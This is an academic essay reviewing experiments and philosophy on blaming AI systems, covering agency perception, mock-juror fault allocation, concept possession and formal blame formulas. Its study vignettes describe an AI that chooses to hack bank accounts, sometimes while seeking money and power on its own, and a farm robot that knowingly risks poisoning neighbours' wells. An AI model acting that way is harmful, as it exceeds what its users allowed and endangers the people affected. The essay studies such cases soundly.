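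The three-version study is a better guide here. With about 45 readers per story, a p-value of .047 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The three-version study had about 173 readers for each ending, enough to detect a difference of that size more than nine times in ten, but it found no significant effect of the ending on blame for the robot. In a study of self-driving cars by Joo-Wha Hong, the extra blame that people gave to AI drivers grew with the amount of harm, which is the opposite pattern. Stuart and Kneer worry that if people scold an AI less when it does more harm, a system that learns from their feedback could learn to take risks with people's safety, but the .047 result is weak support for that worry.

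### Agency and experience

Much of the research on how people judge machines goes back to a survey that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2007. They asked 2,399 people about the mental capacities of thirteen characters, including a baby, a robot and God, and found that the answers varied along two dimensions. Ratings for planning and self-control tended to go together, as did ratings for pain and fear. The researchers called the first group of capacities agency and the second experience. People rated the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child for agency, and about the same as a dead person for experience. Gray and Wegner later argued that people hold something responsible mainly because they perceive agency in it, and think it can be wronged mainly because they perceive experience in it.

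Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, applied this scheme to fourteen real AI systems and twelve other things for comparison. Each of 975 people in the United States rated half of the list on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers measured what they call moral agency by combining answers to two questions, one about how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and the other about how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

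Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored highest of the AIs with 55, about the same as a chimpanzee. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat, and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, about the same as a crab. An adult human scored 94. A dinner plate scored 9, so a low score on this scale doesn't mean much.

People gave higher moral agency scores to those of the fourteen AIs they thought had more agency, as Gray and Wegner would expect. But they also gave higher scores to those they thought had more experience, and the two effects were about the same size. The link between experience and moral agency was stronger for AIs than for the other things on the list. If that reflects how people think, feelings may matter more for blaming machines than the three-version study suggests.

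A correlation can't show that it does, for several reasons:

- The judgement of responsibility may come first and shape how people see the mind. Swiderska and Küster, whose work Stuart and Kneer describe, found that people saw less mind in robots that behaved cruelly than in kind ones.
- People answered all the questions about an AI on the same page, so somebody who was impressed by ChatGPT may have marked it up on everything.
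- Something else about the AIs may affect both ratings. Sophia, a robot with a human face, scored fairly high for experience and for moral agency, and the face could account for both.

The order of the scores also doesn't fit well with the idea that agency is what counts. Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AIs for agency but relatively low for moral agency. The car scored highest for moral agency, and the obvious difference is that a car can kill someone.

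### Changing one belief at a time

To get beyond correlations, researchers have to change what people believe about a machine and see how their judgements change. This is difficult because people fill in whatever the description leaves out. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, using a fictional AI assistant called Corion in four experiments with 2,702 people. The autonomous Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room, and decides to stop its calculations and read about wind instead. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content long afterwards.

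Readers who learned only that Corion was autonomous rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher (out of 100) than readers who learned only that it was not. Readers who learned only that it could feel rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than readers who learned only that it couldn't. In the last two experiments every reader learned about both traits, for example that Corion was autonomous but felt nothing, and information about one trait then had only a small effect on ratings of the other.

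This strengthens the suspicion that participants in the three-version study assumed the social robot had feelings, though its description didn't mention any. Stating in each description what the robot lacks would help.

Pauketat and colleagues also found that autonomy consistently made AI seem slightly more threatening, while sentience did so in only one of three experiments. We don't know whether either trait affects blame. Every participant read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake at work and made it stay late, but Pauketat and colleagues don't report asking whether Corion deserved this.

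Dawtry and Callan, at the University of Essex, found that people saw more agency in a machine involved in an accident, and blamed it more, when the story called it an "autonomous robot" rather than a "machine". Since people saw almost no feeling in either, perceived feeling is unlikely to explain the extra blame. The label might have increased blame by suggesting that the machine had a mind, or equally by suggesting that nobody else was in control.

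### A perceived mind, or something simpler?

Perhaps, then, people blame a machine without seeing much of a mind in it. They may be responding to how independently it acted, how directly it caused the harm, or whether it broke a rule. Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself in their story about the bank accounts. A little over fifty people read each version.

| What happens | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
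|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 47 | 87 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides for itself to seek money and power, and chooses hacking | 73 | 49 |

The AI breaks into the same accounts in all three versions, so it causes the loss equally directly and breaks the same rule. Yet it got 26 points more blame in the second version than in the first. Causing harm and breaking a rule can't explain that difference by themselves, but who chose the crime can. It made no further difference when the AI also chose the ultimate aim, so people don't seem to blame an AI in proportion to its overall independence.

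Closeness to the harm still affects blame. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the attack, and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, people gave the tool 79 points of blame and the language model 70. If blame depended only on perceived mental capacity, one would expect the language model to get more.

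*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares perceived autonomy and perceived mind as explanations for how people divide responsibility between humans and AI. In one experiment, 602 people read about a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI system or another employee. An audit finds that the team made a mistake but doesn't say who made it. People assigned responsibility on a slider from 0 (the partner) to 100 (the employee), and their ratings were about 65 when the partner was an AI and about 53 when it was a human. They also saw the employee as more autonomous relative to an AI than to a human colleague, and in a statistical model this difference in perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the 12-point gap. A further experiment with 601 people found a similar shift towards the human, but differences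 in perceived mind did not account for it. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people hold the AI less responsible because of its restricted role in the workplace rather than because they think it lacks the mental ability.

This evidence is less decisive than it seems. People rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, using the same kind of slider between the same two partners, so some of the agreement may come from the format or from a wish to be consistent. The experiments were not preregistered. Since nobody in the story knows who made the mistake, someone who answered 65 might only have meant that the human probably made it, which is a guess about the cause rather than a judgment about who deserves blame.

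Autonomy also can't explain the largest effect in this area of research. In every story in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, the robot makes its own decisions, uses the same fertilizer and causes the same pollution, yet blame changed by about a standard deviation depending on whether the robot knew about the pollution. People seem to consider both whether the harmful choice was the machine's own and whether it knew what it was doing. These are close to the control and knowledge conditions that philosophers apply to humans. They also match the reasons people gave when Carro and Lagnado asked them to explain their ratings in the original hacking story. About 26% of the explanations mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned breaking a norm.

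The contrast between "autonomy" and "a perceived mind" is partly a difference in wording. What Gray, Gray and Wegner called agency includes both choosing and knowing, and someone who thinks that an AI chose to rob a bank already credits it with something like a mind. There is much weaker evidence that people also need to see feelings in a machine to blame it. That evidence consists mainly of the correlations that Ladak and colleagues found, and neither the three-version study nor the Essex studies support the idea.

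### Who else gets the blame

In most of these experiments, people could blame the AI without blaming anyone else less, but their answers still depended on which candidates they were asked to rate. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into its two parts, blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 points to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Adding the company that had built the AI without ever testing whether it might do such a thing also lowered the user's ratings, but left the AI's almost unchanged.

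*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a mock-juror experiment on what happens to an AI's share of the fault when the law does not recognise it. In the study, 199 people in the United States judged incidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. They first learned some of the tests courts use for fault, including whether someone failed to take care and whether the harm was foreseeable. They then divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI.

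The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and had them divide the fault again among the other three. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim rather than all of it going to the company. This is partly arithmetic, because the shares have to add up to 100% and a juror who scales up everyone else's in proportion will add something to the victim's.

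But even a small addition to the victim's share of the fault can cost the victim a great deal. A victim who lost $100,000 and was 1% at fault gets nothing under contributory negligence and $99,000 under comparative negligence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover the full amount due to them from any company or user who deployed or used the AI carelessly. Kneer and Stuart feared that a company could use its robot to avoid blame, and these results add the possibility that the person the robot harmed pays for the damage.

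### From invented stories to real blame

An experiment of this kind is a good way to find out what difference a detail makes. Because participants in *Guilty Artificial Minds* were randomly assigned a version to read, those who learned that the robot knew about the pollution were otherwise much like those who learned that it didn't, so the sentence about knowledge is the best explanation for the difference in blame. The overall level of blame is much less informative. Stuart and Kneer report that in several experiments 60 to 70% of people were comfortable blaming an artificial agent. About 64% of the mock jurors, however, assigned the AI no fault. The mock jurors applied definitions of fault, judged accidents instead of deliberate choices, and could blame three other parties. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

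In a story, readers are also told what the AI knows, and they have no reason to doubt a line like "Jarvis knows this". After a real accident, people must work out what information the system had, often from the statements of a company with an interest in the answer. Blame for real AI systems may therefore depend more on whom people believe than on how they reason about knowledge.

It is also unclear whether a reader who gives the robot 5 out of 7 for blame feels the resentment that Strawson described. The reader may only be judging that the robot did badly, and none of these experiments measured resentment.

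Finally, people's answers may change over time. In their second experiment, Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient increased support for bans on advanced AI. In their third it reduced support, and in their fourth it made no difference. They suggest that the arrival of ChatGPT between the second and third experiments may have changed how people reacted, though they had also changed how they labelled the descriptions. Participants in *Guilty Artificial Minds* judged Jarvis before most people had talked with a machine.

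Courtroom verdicts can't replace the stories, because an AI system is never a party to a case and jurors never say how much they would have blamed one. Public reactions to real incidents are the more natural check, but nobody can rerun an incident with a system that didn't know.

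## The argument from concepts

Readers blamed Jarvis far more when the story told them that it knew about the pollution. Whether they were right to depends partly on whether it could have known. One argument implies that the simplest version of the robot could not, because it lacks the concept POLLUTION:

1. An agent is reckless about a harm only if it is aware that its act may cause that harm.
2. An agent can be aware that its act may cause pollution only if it can think about pollution.
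3. An agent can think about pollution only if it has the concept POLLUTION.
4. The simple Jarvis does not have that concept.
5. So the simple Jarvis cannot be reckless about pollution, whatever figures its database contains.

Step 1 follows from the definition of recklessness. If the other steps are correct, the simple robot has an excuse. The argument doesn't show that a robot with the concept deserves blame, since an agent may have to meet other conditions too.

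One gap is that an agent can know about the same harm under another description. A tanner in 1700 who emptied his vats upstream of the village well may have had no concept of pollution, but if he had noticed that people who drank such water fell sick, he was still reckless. So the excuse works only if the robot lacks every concept under which it could have recognised the harm. HUMAN HEALTH matters more than POLLUTION, because a robot with only POLLUTION might know that the groundwater was being polluted but not know that this could hurt anyone.

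Philosophers also disagree about whether the agent must be conscious of the danger when it acts. Michael Zimmerman thinks it must, because a belief that is not conscious at the time can play no part in the agent's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that opponents point to a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. She seems blameworthy even though she was not thinking of the allergy. And if Zimmerman were right, people could escape blame by deliberately not thinking about what they were doing. On the opponents' view, a 20% figure stored in Jarvis's memory could be enough, provided that Jarvis has the concepts to understand it.

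### Harm without wrongness

Kneer and Stuart gave their cleverer robots the concepts POLLUTION and HUMAN HEALTH, which are concepts of harm rather than moral concepts such as WRONG and DUTY. An agent needs moral concepts only if blame requires it to believe that its act is wrong, and not just to be aware of what makes the act wrong.

Recklessness in the legal sense requires only the concepts of harm. A jury asks whether the farmhand disregarded a risk to the neighbours, and he can't defend himself by saying that he saw nothing immoral in doing so. Moral blame is more contested. Gideon Rosen thinks it unfair to blame someone who believes, through no fault of his own, that he has no compelling moral reason to stop. Other philosophers hold that blame depends on the quality of an agent's will, meaning its regard for other people. They would blame an ancient slaveholder who beats a slave, even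 if he has never questioned slavery, because the beating shows that the slave's interests count for nothing with him. Matthew Talbert, one of these philosophers, sees nothing unfair in blaming a person who knowingly and deliberately harms us, even if we could not reasonably expect him to see that it was wrong.

Even if Talbert is right about people, it may not follow that Jarvis could be blameworthy without the concept WRONG. The slaveholder could have cared about the slave, or at least cares about somebody. A robot whose program gives no weight to human health also puts potatoes ahead of the neighbours' health, but it is doubtful that this amounts to contempt, since a lawn sprinkler is just as indifferent. The concepts of harm may therefore be enough for knowing about the risk but not for the ill will that, on this view, makes blame appropriate.

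Nomy Arpaly's work challenges the argument from the opposite direction. In her reading of *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery because he responds to Jim's humanity, although he can't articulate this even to himself and believes he is doing wrong. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise, and that people can likewise deserve blame without being aware of what makes their acts wrong. Most philosophers who share her view still require the agent to know what it is doing and what will probably follow. Her view also assumes that the agent can respond to moral reasons, consciously or not, and nothing in the description of the simple Jarvis suggests that it can.

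### What it takes to have a concept

Correct use is neither sufficient nor necessary for having a concept. A smoke alarm can distinguish smoky air from clean air almost perfectly without having the concept SMOKE. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who fears that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so the patient is misapplying the concept, but he must have it to be wrong about arthritis.

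Gareth Evans proposed a test of recombination in 1982, which philosophers call the generality constraint. If a thinker can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G, it must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. A robot that can think that the river is low and the wells are polluted should be able to think that the wells are low and the river is polluted. Elisabeth Camp pointed out that a system can pass this test weakly or strongly. It passes weakly if it would form the new thought whenever it received the right stimulus, such as a river sensor detecting fertilizer, and strongly if it can form the thought without that stimulus.

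Recklessness seems to require the strong version. A risk concerns something that hasn't happened, so Jarvis must be able to think of polluted wells while the wells are still clean. It must also be able to combine that thought with others, such as who drinks from the wells and whether half the dose would be safer. If Jarvis can't use the figure of 20% in any such thought, the figure can't count as a reason against spreading the fertilizer.

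It is less clear how freely concepts must recombine. Nicholas Shea, replying to critics in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, starts from the representations people use when they deliberate and leaves it to research to find out what these are like. He grants that they might not recombine freely, and that thought might instead get its flexibility from clever inferences between representations with more limited uses. In that case, a robot that could combine POLLUTION with only a few other concepts might still be deliberating about pollution. A stricter commentary on the same blog, *Distinctively Human*, denies that language models have genuine concepts.

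A third approach looks outside the thinker's head. Hilary Putnam and Burge argued that what people's words and thoughts are about depends partly on their community. Most people who worry about viruses know little about them, but they are thinking about viruses because they use the word as others do and would accept correction from a virologist. This view is called social externalism. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use the wider externalist tradition to explain how humans and AI systems could understand each other. Their interest is partly practical, since people who let an AI system make decisions about creditworthiness or cancer assume that it tracks the same things they do. A robot that picked up the word "pollution" from safety documents, and would change how it used the word if a chemist corrected it, might share our concept without having tasted bad water or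 seen anyone fall ill. (Some philosophers would make an exception for concepts like PAIN, which they think require having felt it.)

If concepts are that easy to acquire, having one is not enough for recklessness. Suppose a farmhand reads on a sack that it contains organophosphates. He defers to chemists about what these are and has no idea that they are poisonous. He can think that the sack contains organophosphates, but he isn't reckless about poisoning anyone. To be reckless, he would also need some beliefs about organophosphates, including that they can hurt people. The same goes for Jarvis and pollution. This view is compatible with step 3 of the argument, but step 3 will excuse far fewer robots, and most of the dispute will be about what they believe.

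The figure also has to mean something to the robot. According to Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, an internal state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing. Suppose Jarvis's designers copied the safety sheet into its database for an inspector to read, and nothing the robot does depends on it. The inspector could then understand the 20% as a figure about pollution, but Jarvis would only be storing it, as a filing cabinet would.

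### Concepts of self and of morality

Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby think a moral agent needs much more than concepts of harm. In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts* (2014) they require self-conscious awareness and conceptual abilities well beyond those of most creatures that have concepts, including a well-developed "moral space of reasons". The agent must also be able to communicate its moral outlook, have a suitable body, belong to a culture with moral practices and be, in some substantive sense, alive.

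Their later paper, *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics*, defines moral agency as the capacity to take responsibility for one's actions as well as to be held responsible for them. To take responsibility for the poisoned wells, Jarvis would have to be able to think that it was the one who poisoned them, which requires a concept of itself, and that it should not have done so, which requires a concept of morality. Parthemore and Whitby compare present artefacts with newborn infants, who can't take responsibility either. Infants usually develop this capacity, but Parthemore and Whitby hold that no amount of time or patience will turn today's machines into moral agents.

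The argument depends on the definition. A philosopher who thinks that blame requires only knowingly disregarding others can reply that we hope a wrongdoer will take responsibility after the act, but one who was never capable of doing so may still be blameworthy. The argument is stronger for accountability, because demanding an apology makes little sense when the target can't recognise that it has done anything. Even there, the need for concepts of self and morality doesn't explain why the agent must be alive.

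Parthemore and Whitby also object to treating moral agency as a matter of passing or failing a test. Colin Allen and colleagues had proposed a "Moral Turing Test", in which a machine counts as a moral agent if it makes the right decision often enough. In *When is any agent a moral agent?*, Parthemore and Whitby (2013) instead suggest mapping the nature and extent of an agent's moral agency with tools from conceptual spaces theory. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed this theory, which treats concepts as regions in a geometric space. For example, the concept RED is a region in a space of colours with dimensions such as hue and brightness, and a particular shade can lie in the middle of that region or near its edge.

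One could place agents in a similar way, by how well they understand harm, themselves and moral reasons. The social Jarvis would be closer to an adult human than the simple Jarvis is in understanding harm, but perhaps no closer in understanding itself. This graded comparison suits blame, which also comes in degrees. But someone would have to decide how much each kind of understanding counts, and the comparison doesn't show how close to an adult an agent has to be before it makes sense to resent it.

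### A logic of awareness

Kneer and Stuart's story describes the simple Jarvis as aware of a 20% chance of pollution but lacking the concept POLLUTION, which looks contradictory. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, provided a way to describe such an agent, using logics for people and machines whose reasoning is limited. In one of these logics, roughly, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it.

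In this kind of logic, an agent implicitly believes a statement if the statement is true in every situation that the agent considers possible. It explicitly believes the statement if it is also aware of it:

explicit belief = implicit belief + awareness

Implicit belief includes everything that follows from what the agent already believes. Anyone who knows the rules of multiplication implicitly believes the correct product of any two hundred-digit numbers. Nobody would blame an engineer for ignoring a danger she believed in only implicitly, so recklessness must require explicit belief. On this view, the simple Jarvis could implicitly believe that the fertilizer carries a 20% risk of pollution without the awareness that would make the belief explicit.

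This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that the robot is unaware. In Fagin and Halpern's approach, whoever builds the model lists the statements the agent is aware of. Other logics derive awareness from the agent's stored beliefs. In those logics, a database entry labelled "pollution" might be enough to make Jarvis aware of pollution, which the argument from concepts denies. Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, rejects the equation of explicit belief with implicit belief plus awareness and offers a different framework.

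Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, note that models of Fagin and Halpern's type are best read from the viewpoint of an outside observer. They contrast these with models that contain several descriptions of the world, some with a richer vocabulary than others, so that part of the model can represent the world as the agent sees it. Jarvis would have a description in terms of potatoes, dollars and yields, and its engineer would have one that also covers pollution. The question of whether the wells are safe does not arise for Jarvis, which makes it different from a farmhand who wonders about their safety and doesn't bother to check.

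### Putting a number on blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, show how an agent's beliefs could enter into a calculation of blame. They begin with a "degree of responsibility", which measures how critical an act was to an outcome and is much narrower than moral responsibility. If the act was a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for her was decisive, so k is 0 and each of her voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. When she wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has 1/6. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, this matches the way people share out responsibility,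 at least qualitatively.

An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considers possible before it acts, weighted by the probability it gives each one. Chockler and Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

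The same calculation works for the farm. The social Jarvis considers two situations possible. In one, with a probability of 0.2, the fertilizer reaches the groundwater and is the only cause of the pollution, so the degree of responsibility is 1. In the other, with a probability of 0.8, there is no pollution and the degree of responsibility is 0. The degree of blame is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

The figure is 0.2 whether or not the neighbours later fall ill, because it depends only on what the robot believed beforehand. Similarly, the ending made no significant difference to how much readers in the three-version study blamed Jarvis.

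The simple Jarvis has no variable for pollution in its model of the farm. Spreading fertilizer pollutes nothing in any of the situations it considers, so every term in the sum is 0, and its degree of blame is therefore 0. If the wells do become polluted, its degree of responsibility is 1, but its degree of blame is still 0. Chockler and Halpern get the same result for a doctor who gives a patient a drug without being aware that it can kill people with high blood pressure.

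The doctor, however, can think about death and believes that the drug won't cause it, while the simple Jarvis has no opinion about pollution. Strictly speaking, the formula has no value for an outcome that the agent's model can't express. To get 0, an observer has to add pollution to Jarvis's model and assume that Jarvis sees no connection between it and the fertilizer. An observer who counts the figure in the database as a belief would add the connection too and get 0.2. The calculation therefore can't settle whether Jarvis needs the concept of pollution, because the observer has to decide that before starting.

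Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and what else it could have done. A farmer who ran the same risk because it was the only way to prevent a famine would also score 0.2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives. They ask how much more likely the act made the harm than another available act would have, and they reduce the answer if the other act would have cost the agent more:

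blameworthiness = (risk of the act − risk of the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

If the difference in risk or the extra cost is negative, it counts as 0. N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less cost counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest score is used.

If Jarvis's only alternative is a harmless fertilizer that costs $10,000 more, and N is $50,000, blameworthiness is 0.2 × 40,000/50,000, or 0.16. If N is $1 million, it is 0.198. The paper gives no rule for choosing N and acknowledges that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective.

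The two measures differ when somebody else would have done the damage anyway. They would differ, for example, if the next farm were certain to spread the same fertilizer and either farm's load were enough to pollute the groundwater under any soil that let it through.

| What Jarvis believes and can do | Chockler and Halpern | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of the 20% risk; a harmless alternative costs the same | 0.2 | 0.2 |
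| Knows of the risk; the alternative costs $10,000 more (N = $50,000) | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Knows of the risk; the next farm will spread the same fertilizer | 0.1 | 0 |
| Has no variable for pollution | 0, by assumption | 0, by assumption |

On Chockler and Halpern's measure, one other thing would have to change before the pollution depended on Jarvis, so k is 1 and Jarvis's blame is halved. On the later measure, Jarvis gets no blame, because holding back would not have lowered the risk. If the next farm also has a robot like Jarvis, both robots get 0 and the village has nobody to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem when fishermen together empty a fishery, and suggest that people also judge the group as a single agent. They leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

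### Blame for not knowing

People can deserve blame for harm they didn't expect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who sincerely believes that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would calculate his blameworthiness from the probabilities he should have assigned, and they say the same about a drunk driver who thinks he is unlikely to hit anyone. If the simple Jarvis should have had the concept POLLUTION, its blameworthiness score rises from 0 to 0.2. It still wouldn't be reckless, since it wasn't aware of the risk, but the argument from concepts would no longer show that it is blameless.

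Zimmerman and Rosen think that ignorance is rarely a person's own fault. They hold that someone is to blame for not knowing only if he caused his ignorance by an earlier "benighting act", such as throwing away the manual, and is to blame for that act. If he threw the manual away without realising that it mattered, we have to look for an even earlier act that explains why he didn't realise. The search can end only in something he did while believing it was wrong. An agent without the concept WRONG can't have that belief, so the search never ends, and Zimmerman and Rosen would have to excuse the simple Jarvis for everything it does.

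Most philosophers find this too lenient even for humans, and some of them, called capacitarians, hold that an agent can be to blame if it should and could have known better. George Sher gives the example of Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A row with the staff keeps her there for hours, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She bears the dog no ill will, and leaving it for what she expects to be a few minutes isn't careless, but she could have remembered it. Rudy defends a view of this kind in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* and argues that tracing ignorance back to an earlier choice relies on too narrow an idea of control.

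It is harder to blame an agent for lacking a concept than for lacking a fact. Alessandra has the concepts DOG and HEAT, so she only had to remember. An agent without the concept POLLUTION can't ask whether the fertilizer pollutes, but it might be able to notice an unfamiliar word on the safety sheet and find out what it means. Jarvis could not have known better if its software can't learn new concepts. But if Jarvis can learn them and skipped the safety documents because reading them would have delayed the harvest, it is more like the lazy doctor.

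That settles whether Jarvis could have known, but whether it should have known is a harder question. Capacitarians say that Alessandra ought to have remembered the dog because she had a moral obligation to look after it. If a robot has no moral obligations, there is nothing it morally ought to have known. So anyone who blames Jarvis for its ignorance already assumes that it is a moral agent, which is the point in dispute.

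A robot may lack a concept because of how its builder designed it. Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that designed systems generally can't be responsible because they are not autonomous, though some kinds of design might produce agents that are. A robot with a fixed list of concepts fits this view well, since its designers decided what it could think about. But people don't choose their first concepts either. A six-year-old whose family never taught him that animals can suffer has a good excuse for mistreating one, but by forty his excuse is much weaker because he has had decades to learn. A robot that keeps learning after it leaves the factory could lose its excuse in the same way, if it is the kind of thing that can have obligations. Its builder might still share the blame, as parents sometimes do.

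Shill & Co.'s decision to use the simple Jarvis is the nearest thing to a benighting act in this case, because the company could have found out beforehand what the robot was unable to think about.

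## The argument from theory of mind and language

The argument from concepts is about what Jarvis could have known before it spread the fertilizer, while the argument from theory of mind and language is about whether it could respond to blame afterwards. A neighbour might say to Jarvis, "You knew this could make us ill. How could you?" On one influential view, to blame someone is to make a complaint like this, so the only proper targets of blame are agents that can understand the complaint and answer it. That would explain why theory of mind and language matter. Kneer and Stuart similarly suggested that blame is a kind of social feedback.

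### Blame as something said to someone

The view goes back to Strawson's reactive attitudes. Pamela Hieronymi's book on Strawson, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, gives their general form, in which x reacts to what x takes to be the quality of y's will towards z. When I resent how you treated me, x and z are the same person. In indignation, z is somebody else. In guilt, x and y are the same person, because I react to my own will. Frustration doesn't have this form, since you can be frustrated with a jammed printer without thinking it has any attitude towards you. If the neighbour resents Jarvis, she must think the robot has something like a will towards her.

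In *Free Will XI*, Holton sorts the cases in which Strawson thought people drop these attitudes into two types. In the first, an ordinary agent was pushed, was under terrible duress or didn't realise the harm the act would do. In the second, the agent is a child, is mentally ill or is for some other reason scarcely an agent. The argument from concepts gives the simple Jarvis an excuse of the first type, while the argument in this section would put it in the second. Strawson thought that in cases of the second type we take an "objective attitude" and treat the agent as something to manage, cure or train. We can fight or negotiate with such a person, but we can't quarrel or reason with him. Engineers normally take this attitude to a faulty robot.

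Gary Watson developed Strawson's idea by treating the reactive attitudes as a form of address. To resent someone is to make a demand of them, which is pointless if they can't understand it. Michael McKenna compares the process to a conversation. The wrongdoer conveys by his act how little the victim counts, the victim replies by blaming him, and he then has to apologise, offer an excuse or defend what he did.

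Miranda Fricker thinks this exchange has a purpose. *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) takes as its main example neighbours who promised to look after your dog while you were away for the weekend but never walked him. When you return, you let them know, with feeling, that they are at fault. Fricker argues that such blame aims at remorse, a painful recognition of the wrong one has done. If it succeeds, the wrongdoer and the victim come closer to a shared understanding of what happened, and the wrongdoer is likely to behave better.

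These four accounts require different things of the wrongdoer.

| Account | Blame is | The wrongdoer must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | A reaction to ill will or indifference | Show regard for others, or a lack of it |
| Watson | A demand | Understand the demand |
| McKenna | A reply that invites an answer | See what the act conveyed to the victim, and answer for it |
| Fricker | An attempt to bring about remorse | See the wrong from the victim's side and be sorry for it |

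### Wrongdoers who will never answer

Watson himself saw that someone who has rejected morality completely may be beyond the reach of any moral demand, in which case the view seems to exempt the worst people from blame. Wallace calls this one of two damning problems for Strawson's theory.

People also blame wrongdoers they will never speak to, including the dead. Holgado (2019), in *What's the Point of Silent Blame?*, argues that Fricker fails to connect unexpressed blame with her central case. Brink and Nelkin (2024), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, think that all blame shares a core, and that features that are only typical of blame belong to a looser "syndrome". If they are right and communication is only typical, a robot could be blameworthy even if it could not understand what its accusers said.

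Fricker accepts that blame can be silent, distant and even unemotional. Two friends who hear about a strike on the radio may blame different sides without being upset with anyone. She argues that this kind of blame derives from the face-to-face kind, because the friend who blames the management is making an accusation on the strikers' behalf that the strikers would be entitled to make themselves. On this view, someone who reads about the robot Jarvis in an experiment and rates its blame at 5 out of 7 would be making an accusation on the neighbours' behalf. If it makes no sense for the neighbours to accuse Jarvis, the reader has no accusation to make for them.

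### Three uses of theory of mind

An agent might need theory of mind to foresee harm, to understand an accusation or to change in response to one. In each case, it may be enough to predict what people will think and do, or the agent may also have to care about them. A confidence trickster is a good test of whether prediction is enough, because he predicts his victims' thoughts very well and doesn't care what happens to them.

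Foreseeing harm takes only prediction. Knowing that polluted water makes people ill requires chemistry and medicine, not theory of mind. But predicting that the neighbours will go on drinking it requires recognising their false belief that their wells are clean. A robot that assumed everyone knew what it knew would expect them to stop. Theory of mind matters even more for harms like humiliation and betrayal, which depend on what the victim thinks. The trickster foresees all of this without caring about it, and nobody treats his lack of concern as an excuse.

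Understanding an accusation is harder. Fricker compares blaming to warning. If I warn you that your hot chocolate will burn your tongue and you think I am quoting a film, I haven't fully succeeded in warning you, because you didn't recognise what I was trying to do. Jarvis could make a similar mistake by taking "How could you?" as a question about its spraying equipment. To avoid this, it has to realise that the neighbour believes it knew about the danger, and that she wants it to recognise that she holds this against it. Prediction again seems to be enough, since the trickster understands accusations well enough to know what will calm his accusers. Some philosophers reply that he doesn't fully understand the accusations unless he sees his victims' suffering as a reason to stop. This debate usually focuses on psychopathy.

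Changing in response to blame in the way Fricker has in mind takes more than prediction. The neighbours who neglected your dog may be sorry only because you now refuse to water their plants, which isn't remorse. The trickster changes too, by choosing victims who are less likely to complain. But Fricker thinks blame can change even people who saw no reason to act differently. You treat the wrongdoer as if he already recognised the reason, and because he wants your respect, he begins to recognise it. Fricker takes this idea from Bernard Williams, who called it a proleptic mechanism. It requires the wrongdoer to care what the person blaming him thinks, even if he doesn't yet care about the victim. Nothing in the description of the social Jarvis suggests that it wants anyone's respect.

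An agent without concern can still be blameworthy, since the trickster is as blameworthy as anyone. If concern matters, it must matter as a capacity, which the trickster has but fails to use. He may be devoted to his daughter, for instance. Jarvis may lack that capacity, and predicting people better would not give it one.

### Replying with reasons

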